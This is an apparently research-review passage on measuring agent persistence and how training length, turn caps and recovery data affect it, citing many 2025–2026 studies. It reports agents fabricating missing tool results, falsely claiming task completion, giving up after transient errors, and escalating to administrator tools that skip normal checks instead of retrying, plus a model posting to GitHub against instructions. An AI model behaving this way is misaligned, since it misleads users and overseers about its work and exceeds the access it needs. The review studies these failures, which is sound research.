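Suppose agents have a 2% chance of giving up on each turn, whether or not their tools are reliable. Their chance of finishing on each turn is 10% with reliable tools and 2% with unreliable ones. Under a cap of forty turns, the agents give up in 17% of runs with reliable tools and 40% of runs with unreliable ones, because unreliable tools keep them working for longer and they have more turns on which to quit. Comparing hazards, meaning the chance of giving up on a given turn among runs still in progress, would correctly show no difference in persistence. To measure persistence per obstacle, researchers can calculate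 the hazard per failure instead of per turn, for example as the chance of giving up after the third failure among runs that had a third failure.

The usual calculation also requires a cap that does not depend on how the run is going. If the software stops agents that appear stuck, it removes the runs in which quitting might have been most likely. Agents that know the cap may also behave differently as it approaches. Bouke notes that in that case, estimates remain valid for the budget tested but may not apply to another. For example, a hazard measured under a cap of 40 turns may be a poor estimate for an agent with 400.

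### Stopping before the work is done

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested whether agents keep going until they have done a stated amount of work. Their benchmark, PushBench, might ask an agent to find 50 items in a software repository that fit a description, and a program checks each item the agent submits. If $D_t$ is the set of distinct items submitted by step $t$, and $V(x) = 1$ when item $x$ is valid, the agent's verified progress is

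$$v_t = |\{x \in D_t : V(x) = 1\}|$$

With a target of $N$ items, a false completion is a final message that claims success while $v_t < N$. Premature stopping means ending without such a claim, or asking the user a question, while $v_t < N$. The error in a reported count $c$ is $|c - v_t|/N$, and repeated work is measured separately. Counting a question to the user as premature stopping makes sense here because the agent needs no help, but it would be wrong if the agent had met a real barrier.

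How often a model gives up is a poor measure of persistence by itself. In one standard setup, gpt-5.4 stopped prematurely in 58% of runs and ran out of steps in 25%. The weaker gpt-4.1-mini looks much more persistent because it never stopped prematurely and ran out of steps in 92% of runs, but it found only about five valid items per run, compared with twelve for gpt-5.4, and roughly nine in ten of its submissions were duplicates.

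Software that prevented gpt-4.1 from stopping early did not help much either, raising the model's success rate by 8 percentage points (95% interval −3 to 22). Software that also recorded which items the model had submitted and which pages it had searched raised the success rate by 42 points. Much of the apparent lack of persistence was therefore a failure to keep track of progress.

Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, each completed seven of nine tasks with a target of 50 items but only three of nine with a target of 100. Cai and colleagues deliberately kept the items easy, so the result concerns persistence through a large amount of work with little resistance.

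Evidence about agents that abandon tasks after tool errors is weaker. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 47 tasks in simulated office, shopping and financial software, with more than 300 tools and occasional random failures. They use the term "strategic defeatism" for cases where a model treats a temporary error as final and politely explains why it cannot continue. They found it especially prominent in GPT-5.1, which completed 19% of tasks and made about three calls per task. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55% and made about eleven calls per task.

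These totals are consistent with early abandonment, but Li and colleagues do not report how often models gave up after a failure. GPT-5.1 averaged about 0.33 failed calls per task. If that figure includes the temporary errors, at least two-thirds of its runs contained no failed call, and quitting after tool errors can explain at most about two-fifths of its unsuccessful runs.

### Invented results

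Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied agents that conceal a failure by making up the missing result. They gave four models 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases had a 50% chance of clearing when the agent retried. The other six kinds never cleared, but every task had another way to reach the answer. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, agents gave the correct answer in 45.6%, asserted a wrong or unsupported one in 17.3%, and admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%.

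The researchers found that language models were unreliable judges of behaviour. They asked two models to sort 216 runs into categories such as retry loops, drifting from the task and fabrication, and the two chose the same category for 67%. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the expected agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two judges scored 0.58 on the behaviour categories. When they only had to compare the final answer with the correct one, they agreed on 94% of the same runs, with a kappa of 0.91.

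The second method, checking the answer, is more reliable but less informative, because a correct answer could come from a retry or a workaround. An experiment on persistence needs to measure both behaviour and outcome, so it should code behaviour by applying fixed rules to the log and judge the outcome by checking the answer.

Agents invented results in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned incomplete data that looked normal, but in 15.3% when the system denied them permission. On permanent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times invented results in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. Most of this difference probably comes from the kind of fault rather than from retrying. Incomplete data arrives without an error message, so those runs fall into the low-retry group almost automatically. Where the system plainly denied access, the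 rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

A planned fault does not always obstruct the agent. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, and in another 84 the fault had no effect on the data. Kaynar and colleagues included these runs when calculating the recovery rate, so the agent had nothing to recover from in nearly 10% of the runs they counted.

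When agents were tested without a chain of thought, the share of correct answers hardly changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%, but invented results rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. In this test, reasoning affected how agents failed but not how often they recovered. The success rate alone would not have shown this effect.

### Workarounds and authority

Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they allowed this for tasks with a permission error, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Unlocking a file is a good workaround if the user would want it, but a breach if somebody locked the file on purpose. The call log looks the same in both cases, so the experimenter has to specify in advance what the agent may do.

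*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built around this distinction. In each of 544 scenarios, the agent had six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three had ordinary privileges and three had broader ones, such as administrator access. Each ordinary tool returned a temporary error on the first call and worked on the second. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returns HTTP 503 (server temporarily unavailable) with a message to retry. Instead of retrying, the agent uses an administrator's tool that enrols the student without the normal checks.

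The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a high-privilege tool within five turns while it still has an ordinary tool it hasn't tried. The rate was below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, and 64.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Yang and colleagues also counted how many ordinary tools the agent tried first. GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Since the number of runs that haven't yet escalated can only shrink from one stage to the next, the chance that a remaining run would escalate must have risen as the failures accumulated.

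A measure of task success would count all these cases as successful workarounds. The agents were allowed to use all six tools, so the study measures whether they use more power than a task needs. Doing so is less serious than breaking an explicit instruction, as OpenAI's internal model did when it posted to GitHub. An experiment should record the two behaviors separately, because training might increase one without the other. Yang and colleagues also found that training agents to keep using ordinary tools after temporary errors substantially reduced unnecessary escalation, so agents can learn to persist within limits.

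### Solvable and unsolvable tasks

If every test task is solvable, an agent that never gives up will look ideal. In the invented example below, arm A continues slightly more often than arm B on solvable tasks, but only because its training made it continue in almost every situation.

| | Continues after an obstacle, solvable tasks | Continues after an obstacle, unsolvable tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
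| Before training | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Training arm A | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Training arm B | 85% | 20% | 65 points |

Only the unsolvable tasks reveal that arm B learned when to persist. The comparison works best if the two kinds of task look alike at first, since otherwise the agent may only need to read the error message. But then some retrying is sensible even when the task turns out to be impossible. Suppose that half of all failures are permanent, and that the rest clear with a probability of one half on each retry. After $k$ failed retries, the chance that the failure is permanent is

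$$P(\text{permanent} \mid k) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5^{k}}$$

If a fault is equally likely to be temporary or permanent, and each retry has a 50% chance of succeeding when the fault is temporary, the probability that the fault is permanent is 67% after one failed retry, 89% after three and 97% after five. A single retry is therefore no sign of over-persistence, but a tenth probably is, and researchers should report how the rate of continuing changes with the number of failures so far.

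Researchers can make unsolvable tasks by removing something essential from solvable ones. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed the tools that several models all used when they succeeded at a task. Human checkers confirmed that about 94% of a sample of the resulting tasks were impossible. The false continue rate, the share of impossible tasks that a model judged feasible, ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 on the original tasks (57.9% against 51.1%), so ranking the models by success alone would have favoured the one that was much worse at recognising impossible tasks. The models had to judge feasibility before they started, so an agent that fails this test might still stop sensibly after meeting an obstacle.

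*AgentAbstain* (2026) uses matched pairs, in which the agent should act on one version of a task and hold back on the other. Across 17 models and 263 pairs, accuracy averaged 80.6% when the agent should act and 59.1% when it should hold back. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Scoring by pairs is useful because an agent that always acts, or always refuses, would score zero.

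Agents can also give up too soon, so a good measure should detect both quitting too early and persisting too long. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) uses a persistence score that falls below zero when a participant switches goals prematurely. Two of the models tested had scores similar to people's, while others had extreme scores.

An agent can persist too long in its reasoning as well as in its actions. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that models kept reasoning about number puzzles they could not solve, even when the instructions encouraged them to say so. An agent might write thousands of tokens about a dead end and then stop after one failed call, or it might repeat the call fifty times with hardly any reasoning. An experiment that separates token count from resistance should therefore record both the tokens and the turns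 an agent uses after each failure.

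## Does training on more tokens make agents persist?

Agents trained on longer examples solve more tasks after something has gone wrong, at least up to a point. But the study that shows this most directly lengthened its examples by adding turns, so we can't tell whether the extra tokens themselves mattered.

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to imitate a stronger model at a command line. They used the same 59,407 recorded runs for each copy, but cut the runs off after 4K tokens for the first copy, 8K for the second, 12K for the third and 16K for the fourth (K means 1,024). Each copy then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

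| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Successes without any error | 17 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Successes after at least one error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Share of successes that followed an error | 78% | 74% | 74% | 75% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Hours of training | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

Between 4K and 16K, successes after an error rose by 36% and successes without any error rose by 59%. The longer examples therefore seem to have made the model better at the tasks in general, which could explain the first increase without any growth in persistence. Dang and colleagues don't count the failed attempts that included an error, so we can't calculate how often each model recovered. They identified errors by searching the terminal output for messages such as "command not found", many of which probably came from the agent's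 own mistakes rather than from resistance from the environment.

They also classified successes on 36 tasks by hand, according to whether the agent avoided a pitfall or fell into it and then repaired the damage. The share of recoveries rose slightly, from 39% to 44%.

### From stopping early to carrying on too long

Dang and colleagues conclude that the 4K model tended to stop too early, the 12K model persisted productively and the 16K model persisted too long. Successful attempts took 10.8 turns on average at 12K and 12.7 at 16K. Among successes that followed an error, the average rose from 12.6 turns to 15.1. (The paper calls turns "episodes".)

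One task was to repair a web scraper, a program that collects data from web pages. The 4K model never recovered after seeing the bug. It sometimes accepted the faulty output, or edited the final report instead of the corrupted data behind it. The 16K model often produced a working script, found a small formatting flaw, and then broke the script or kept repeating the same correction.

These cases are informative, but the evidence for a general shift is weak. The averages cover only successful attempts, so they can rise when a model starts solving longer tasks, even if it persists no more on any given task. On the web scraper, the 8K model succeeded in all eight attempts and the 12K model in only three, although the average run stayed at about seven turns. The 4K model did not stop early on a task that used the text editor Vim, where it had the longest runs of all, averaging 28 turns against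 13 for the 8K model.

The best evidence that longer examples help with recovery comes from a task in which the agent has to repair a software build that initially fails. The 12K model succeeded in three of eight attempts, and the 16K model in seven of eight. But if the two models were equally good at this task, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 12% of the time, and this was one of dozens of tasks.

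The paper also offers a theoretical reason for success to level off. Let $H$ be the number of the teacher's decisions that the student learns from, out of at most $T$, and let $N$ be the number of recorded runs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the student's excess error in imitating the whole run satisfies

$$L_T(\hat{\pi}_H) - L_T(\pi_T^{\star}) \le B(H) + C_1\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}(H) + \log(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

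The first term, $B(H)$, is the error from never seeing the later decisions, which the paper assumes doesn't increase as $H$ grows. $\mathcal{C}(H)$ measures how many different policies the examples could distinguish, which cannot fall as $H$ grows. So longer examples leave less out but give the student more to learn from the same number of runs. This analysis concerns how well the student imitates the teacher in situations the teacher reached, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't predict persistence.

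### What a later cut adds

Moving the cut from 4K to 16K does not make the agent reason more in each turn. It mostly adds later turns to the training data. Dang and colleagues express this with a formula. If $n_t(\tau)$ is the number of tokens in run $\tau$ up to and including the teacher's action at turn $t$, a budget of $K$ tokens covers

$$H_K(\tau) = \max\{t : n_t(\tau) \le K\}$$

complete turns. Suppose the teacher writes 600 tokens per turn and meets an error in one turn out of five. The 4K cut then covers six turns and about one error, while the 16K cut covers 27 turns and about five errors, along with whatever the teacher did about them. Tokens, turns, errors and recoveries all increase together.

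Truncating the runs also changes what the student learns about stopping. About two-thirds of the recorded runs were longer than 8K tokens, so the 8K model's only examples of a teacher declaring a task finished came from shorter runs. The 4K model had even fewer such examples. Learning only from the endings of shorter runs could make a model stop early even if neither the token count nor the recoveries had any effect.

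Some of the paper's other experiments suggest that content matters even when length is fixed. The researchers trained the 8K model further on selected runs with a 12K cut, varying which quarter of the eligible runs it received. The model succeeded in 125 attempts after training on the quarter whose continuations were most predictable to the original 8K model, 116 after training on a random quarter, and 108 after training on the least predictable quarter. The gap of 17 between the highest and lowest results is larger than the 14 separating the original 8K and 12K models.

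When the researchers trained further at 16K, the model succeeded on the software build seven times out of eight with the most predictable three-quarters of the runs, but only once out of eight with the least predictable three-quarters. Missing recovery passages can't easily explain the drop, although the researchers suggest that the second selection may have filtered out the ones the task depends on. A model that received only the least predictable half succeeded six times out of eight, and the least predictable three-quarters include everything in that half.

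The student also learns by imitation, not reinforcement learning. It copies the teacher's next action whether or not continuing was a good idea, so the experiment cannot test whether agents persist because persistence earned reward. The researchers also kept only completed runs, which probably contained few examples of the teacher sensibly giving up. A student trained on them might learn to persist too long at any token count.

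### Long reasoning without an environment

A purer test of token count would have a model reason for longer with no environment. Two studies come close to this by linking short mathematics problems into chains.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, built chains from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If $f_j$ is the $j$-th problem, $x_j$ its input and $y_j$ its answer, then

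$$y_j = f_j(x_j), \qquad x_{j+1} = \phi_j(y_j)$$

where $\phi_j$ is a simple rule that turns one answer into a number in the next problem. In one example, a babysitter earns \$10, and a wallet costs ten times that amount. A girl who is saving for the wallet still needs \$5, so somebody else writes five-page letters, and the final answer is the 1,040 pages that this person writes in a year. The model sees the whole chain in one prompt and earns a reward only for the final answer.

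The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, first on single problems and then on chains that grew from two problems to five. Its accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.8%. Training on chains of five from the start produced an accuracy of only 1.5%, because the model almost never earned a reward. The gradual training also raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 5.1% to 10.5%, while ordinary training on single problems raised it to 6.9%.

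Chains require more than skill at each problem. Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems, so it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains if its errors were independent. It solved 35%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the gap to skills such as keeping track of intermediate values. These skills resemble what an agent needs on a long task, but the only failures in a chain are the model's own mistakes.

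*R-HORIZON* (2025) uses harder problems and links them differently. If the answer to the first problem is 809 and the second problem contains the number 4, the prompt replaces the 4 with "the first answer minus 805". Each problem keeps its original answer, but the model has to solve them in order. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model, again rewarding only the final answer by default.

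| | AIME 2024, one problem | AIME 2024, two linked problems | MATH500, eight linked problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.3% | 16.4% | 11.8% |
| Trained on single problems | 57.9% | 16.7% | 8.4% |
| Trained on pairs | 65.4% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Trained on chains of four | 62.9% | 34.8% | 50.6% |

Training on chains of problems helped with both chains and single problems, while training on single problems barely helped with chains. By the end of training, models trained on chains of two or four problems wrote responses about as long as those of the model trained on single problems. In a separate experiment with single problems, the researchers raised the maximum response length in stages. Responses grew considerably in the last stage, but accuracy hardly improved on single problems or on pairs. The number of dependent steps and the number of tokens can therefore vary independently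 even in pure text, so chain training doesn't isolate the effect of tokens unless the experimenter also controls reasoning length.

Neither study measured what its trained models do after a tool fails. The closest measures in *R-HORIZON* cover only the text that models generate. Existing models often stopped after answering only some of the problems, though nothing prevented them from continuing. Training on chains made a model look back beyond the current problem more often, which might help an agent trace a failure to an earlier step.

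Researchers could test this with little compute by taking small models, some trained on single problems and others on chains of problems, and giving them all the same tasks with failing tools. However, many of the existing reasoning models tested in *R-HORIZON* had lost the ability to call tools in web searches. An agent that can't call a tool can't retry the call, so every model would first need the same brief training in tool use.

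Some evidence suggests that training without tools can change how an agent responds to errors. In *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026), a model practised filling in missing pieces of code before its usual training as a coding agent. Among runs that contained an error message, the share that still ended in a working fix rose from 24.8% to 28.8%. About nine runs in ten contained an error message, so this share is almost the same as the overall success rate. Steps per solved task rose from 15.1 to 23.6. The exercise also taught the model about code, and better coding could explain the higher share of fixes without any change in persistence.

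### Equal tokens, with and without recoveries

The obvious control is to train two copies of a model on equal numbers of tokens, with recoveries from errors in only one set. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published version in *CUA-Recovery*, using agents that operate desktop software. They let agents fail, restored the computer to a point at or after the decisive mistake, and had the base model continue with hints until it completed the task. If it couldn't, a stronger model took over. They then removed the hints and trained the base model to produce the successful continuations. They trained a second copy on the same number of tokens from successful runs of the same workflows.

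| | Before training | Trained on successes | Trained on recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed an inherited error | 19.9% | 23.6% | 35.2% |
| Completed a task from a clean start, in at least one of three attempts | 9.2% | 13.8% | 24.5% |

Training on successful runs improved error detection only about a quarter as much as training on recoveries did, and improved performance on fresh tasks 30% as much. So the content of the tokens mattered more than their number.

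But an agent can notice an error without persisting after it. Across six agents, 15.6% of runs where the agent noticed the error went on to complete the task, compared with 12.2% of runs where it didn't. Even after recovery training, the model completed at least one of three attempts in only 4.7% of cases when it took over just after the base model's mistake, and in none when it took over 20 or more steps later. The errors were also the agents' own rather than resistance from the environment, and the same number of tokens may cover different numbers of turns.

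Reinforcement learning can include recoveries more directly. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) saved the computer's state after an agent failed, then let the agent make 16 new attempts from that state. Each update used 128 attempts at fresh tasks and 32 at recovering from failures. The resulting agent recovered more often than one trained with ordinary GRPO in all five categories of error examined. But it had also learned beforehand from a stronger model's recoveries. The researchers had removed recoveries that kept repeating a failed command without useful changes, which favours workarounds over blind retries. Recovery attempts also expose the agent to longer contexts because they start with the history of a failed run, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the obstacles either.

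A cleaner version for imitation would keep every recorded run intact and change only which tokens the model learns to produce. In one arm, the experimenter would leave recoveries in the history but exclude them from the loss, because deleting a recovery could make the rest of the run incoherent, for example if the agent had installed a missing package that later commands need. In the other arm, the experimenter would exclude an equal number of tokens from ordinary turns at similar points in the same runs. Both arms would then have the same histories, turns and number of training tokens. Matching how predictable the excluded passages are would also help, since selecting runs by predictability made such a difference in the work of Dang and colleagues.

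Researchers can vary reasoning without varying turns by starting with runs that contain long reasoning and removing some of it. In a similar design, *TimeWarp* (2026) split each of a web agent's responses into action, thinking, planning and memory, then trained models on the action with different combinations of the other parts. The commands and turns in the examples stay the same, while the number of tokens per turn changes.

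Combining the two manipulations gives four arms. In the invented example below, every run has 40 turns, and one-eighth of its tokens are part of recoveries.

| Reasoning per turn | Excluded from the loss | Tokens the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | Ordinary passages | 10,500 |
| 300 tokens | Recoveries | 10,500 |
| 900 tokens | Ordinary passages | 31,500 |
| 900 tokens | Recoveries | 31,500 |

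If long reasoning makes agents persist, agents in both 900-token arms should continue after failed calls more often than those in the 300-token arms. If agents learn persistence from examples of recovery, excluding those examples should reduce it at both lengths. A larger reduction at 900 tokens would suggest that long reasoning helps mainly when the agent has seen how to use it after an error. The test should also include unsolvable tasks, to detect agents that have merely learned never to stop.

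## Does training with more interactions make agents persist?

Agents allowed more turns during training usually take more turns afterward, and multi-turn reinforcement learning makes agents better at recovering from errors. Neither result shows that an agent has become more willing to continue after an obstacle. Researchers have mostly measured success, episode length and the quality of the next action. Many also varied the number of turns by changing the step cap, which simultaneously affects whether the agent may continue, how many errors it encounters, and how many actions share the final reward.

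### Acting more or thinking more

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of length directly. Its agent ran on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and attempted 62 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The tasks take about six turns on average, and the agent could take up to 30.

Before training anything, the researchers tried three ways of using more tokens. The first made the agent act more by prompting it to check the page and think again after it declared the task finished. The second made it think more by prompting it to reconsider up to four times before each action. The third sampled three to seven possible actions at each turn and took a majority vote.

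In a plot of success rate against total tokens per episode, acting more did best, raising the rate from about 24% to at least 28%. Thinking more levelled off at around 26%, and voting used the most tokens and helped the least. The paper's explanation is that another action can bring in new information, whereas more thinking only reorganises what the agent already has.

The evidence for that ranking is weak. A gap of two percentage points on 62 tasks is about one task per run. When the researchers applied each method once, the success rates were 26.1% for acting, 24.8% for thinking and 25.0% for voting, so the best and worst differed by less than one task.

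The experiment can't measure persistence either, because the software overrode the agent's decision to stop. The software also prompted the agent to think more before every action, but prompted it to act more only when it thought it had finished. In a fairer comparison, the software would wait until the agent declares the task finished, then either ask for another 500 tokens of reasoning or require another look at the page.

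The software showed the agent only its three most recent pages and a list of its past actions, so extra turns added little to the text it had to read. Input length is therefore a smaller confound than it might have been.

### Training under short and long caps

Shen and colleagues then trained agents on the other 750 WebArena tasks with caps of 5, 10 and 20 turns. They used a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the agent attempts tasks and learns to imitate only its successful attempts. Every agent had a cap of 30 turns at test time.

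The agent trained with a cap of 5 turns learned quickly, then got worse with further training. At test time it often stopped too early, with plenty of turns left. The agent trained with a cap of 20 turns ran longer episodes but learned slowly. At first it treated going back and trying random links as good actions in themselves, and it needed several rounds of training to recover. Dang and colleagues saw a similar shift, from stopping early to carrying on too long, when they lengthened recorded examples.

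A cap on episode length also determines which episodes the agent learns from, so early quitting after training on short episodes doesn't by itself show that short episodes teach agents to quit. In the invented example below, a task needs four successful calls, each call has a 50% chance of failing, and the agent always retries. The agent and the environment are the same in every row.

| Step cap | Episodes that finish | Failed calls per finished episode | Failed calls in the training data from 1,000 attempts |
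|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.8% | 0.7 | 125 |
| 10 | 82.8% | 3.0 | 2,492 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 4.0 | 3,976 |

Raising the cap from 5 to 20 gives the agent about thirty times as many examples of overcoming a failed call and about five times as many successful episodes to learn from. If the second agent persists more, the reason could be those examples of overcoming failure rather than the length of its episodes. Shen and colleagues point out that a low cap yields much less training data, which may be why their first agent overfitted.

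The aimless exploration under longer caps has a different cause. The agent imitates every action in a successful episode, including random clicks, much as GRPO reinforces pointless retries. Longer episodes can contain more of these clicks, but *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to individual actions, notes that no general formula relates the resulting noise to the number of turns. The survey also cites a study in which agents trained on sparse rewards settled into repetitive, safe behaviour. Such an agent would take many turns and might look persistent, but it would not be working towards a goal.

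### A cap that rises during training

Shen and colleagues addressed this by starting with a low cap and raising it. They trained an agent for twelve rounds, with a cap of 10 in the first round, 20 in the next two and 30 after that. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of 427 tasks on real websites, the agent succeeded on 64.8% of tasks, compared with 59.1% for an agent trained with a constant cap of 10 and 45.2% for one trained with a constant cap of 30. The untrained model succeeded on 55.8%, so training with a constant cap of 30 made it worse.

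The rising-cap and constant-30 agents had the same cap for nine of the twelve rounds, but their episode lengths changed differently. Under the constant cap, episodes lengthened sharply as the agent shifted toward exploration, while under the rising cap they first shortened and then lengthened. The cap alone therefore did not determine how the agent used its turns. What the agent had already learned when it was first allowed 30 turns also seems to have mattered, although the researchers report a single result for each setup, with no spread across repeated runs.

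They also tracked two actions that might indicate persistence: GoBack, which returns to the previous page, and Bing, which starts a new search. Their combined share of the agent's actions grew once the rising cap reached its maximum, but kept falling under the constant cap of 10. Meanwhile, the rising-cap agent wrote fewer tokens per turn than it had at the start, and far fewer than the agent with a cap of 10.

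The agent that went back more often reasoned less before each action, which is some of the best evidence against the idea that longer reasoning makes agents explore alternatives. Total tokens may still have risen as episodes got longer, so this doesn't rule out an effect of total tokens.

But how often the agent uses GoBack is a poor measure of persistence, even as a share of all actions, because it depends on how many mistakes the agent makes. The instructions also told the agent to use GoBack after a mistake or when it encountered a pop-up.

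More GoBack actions may even mean fewer retries. In one task, the agent had to find an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and more than 50 reviews, and report its baking temperature. Early in training, it kept retrying the first recipe it found. Later in training, when a pop-up blocked one recipe and a second gave no temperature, it returned to the list and found a third. In the terms used for measuring persistence, the agent had replaced retries with workarounds.

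Some of the new behaviour was less useful. After a failed action, the trained agent often returned to Bing, sometimes several times in one episode, instead of trying something else on the same site. On another task, the user asked for a software project from 2022, and the agent noted that the one it had found was from 2021 but submitted it anyway. So an agent that starts new searches more readily isn't necessarily more likely to reject a wrong answer.

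### Longer tasks with the same decisions

An experimenter can change how many turns a task requires instead of how many the agent may take. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that shared the same decision rules and reasoning structure and differed only in the number of actions needed to finish. This is the cleanest published way to vary the required horizon, as opposed to what Wang and colleagues call the realised horizon, which also depends on the agent's mistakes.

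Greater length alone made training severely unstable. Kim and colleagues say this happens because the agent rarely finds a complete solution by chance and, when it does, it is hard to tell which actions deserve the credit.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the first problem grows. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which studies Sudoku puzzles that need an increasing number of moves, uses the schematic relation

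$$S = p^{H}$$

where $p$ is the chance of getting each turn right, $H$ is the number of turns required and $S$ is the chance of success. If $p = 0.9$, the agent succeeds 59% of the time on a task of five turns, 12% on twenty and 1.5% on forty. With GRPO and groups of eight attempts, 89% of groups on the forty-turn task would contain no success at all and so provide no training signal.

The formula assumes that every mistake is fatal. An agent that can repair its mistakes will do better, and its advantage grows with the length of the task. Long tasks could therefore reward recovery strongly in principle, but the agent may still not learn to recover because it succeeds too rarely.

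*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested two ways of shortening the horizon. One let the agent combine several steps into a single action, and the other divided the goal into subgoals. Both improved training on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Models trained this way also did better on longer versions of the tasks at test time.

This counts against the view that agents need long episodes to learn to keep going, since the models continued beyond the lengths they had practised, at least well enough to finish more tasks. But the study measured success and stability, not what agents did after an obstacle. An agent can keep working on a Sudoku without having met a setback, because it can see from the empty cells that it hasn't finished.

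Transfer from short to long tasks also has limits. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned by imitation to complete four-step tasks perfectly. It succeeded on only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step tasks.

In these failures, the model seems to have lost track of what to do and probably did not give up. Even when the researchers supplied a correct history, the model chose the right action after the fourth step only 68.8% of the time on eight-step tasks and 50.4% on sixteen-step tasks. Longer tasks also left the agent with more accumulated material to handle, so the number of steps was not the only difference. A measure of persistence based on how far the model got would wrongly count these errors as giving up.

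### Success under different turn budgets

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced a measure that separates the number of attempts from the number of turns in each. Pass@$(k,T)$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each may last $T$ turns. If an agent makes $n$ attempts under that cap and succeeds in $c_T$ of them, the estimate is

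$$\text{Pass@}(k,T) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_T}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The researchers ran fresh attempts for each value of $T$ instead of cutting long runs short. On questions that needed two independent searches, performance stopped improving after two turns. On questions where the second search depended on the first, a model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81 out of 100 at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 77 before training. It solved five questions that it hadn't solved before training and no longer solved one that it had, a difference small enough to be chance. The search tool always returned the same result for the same query, so repeating a query could never help.

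Allowing many attempts also makes the measure almost insensitive to giving up. An agent that quits in half its episodes and succeeds in the other half has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Researchers studying persistence should look at single attempts or record how each attempt ended.

Zhu and colleagues used this measure with eight attempts to study when multi-turn reinforcement learning helps. They trained one copy of a four-billion-parameter model with the full turn cap on every task. For another copy, they drew the cap at random from ten values ranging from a tenth of the maximum to the maximum, a method they call BudgetMix. The prompt always stated how many turns remained. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once.

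| Task and turns allowed at test time | Before training | Trained with the full cap | Trained with mixed caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 25% of the maximum | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| FrozenLake, 50% | 49.1 | 55.1 | 61.1 |
| FrozenLake, 75% | 58.7 | 68.1 | 72.0 |
| FrozenLake, all 70 turns | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Programming, 25% of the maximum | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| Programming, 50% | 43.5 | 48.0 | 54.3 |
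| Programming, 75% | 47.3 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| Programming, all 10 turns | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |

Training with the full cap helped when the agent had many turns and hurt when it had few. Every programming task is solvable in principle under even the tightest cap, because an agent can submit a complete program in its first turn.

A better explanation is that the agent had learned to rely on later turns to repair earlier ones. On the programming tasks, the average reward per episode rose by 0.331 during training, while the average quality of individual submissions fell by 0.097. An outcome reward doesn't penalise a bad first attempt if the agent fixes it before the cap. An agent trained this way may take more turns partly because it makes more mistakes, so counting its turns or retries would make it look more persistent than it is.

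Mixed caps avoided most of this decline and did not reduce performance when the agent had all its turns, although the average cap in training was only 55% of the maximum. Agents therefore don't need a generous cap in every training episode to do well on long ones. But Zhu and colleagues did not train a comparison model with a constant cap of 55%, so we can't tell whether the variety of caps helped or only the lower average did. They also did not report whether the models differed in how often they gave up.

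### Better recovery or greater willingness?

The strongest evidence that training with more interactions changes how agents respond to trouble comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared two models in the same states. They took an equal number of states from each model's runs and sampled sixteen actions from each model in every state. They then calculated the exact value of each move in FrozenLake and, for programming, ran the submitted code against tests.

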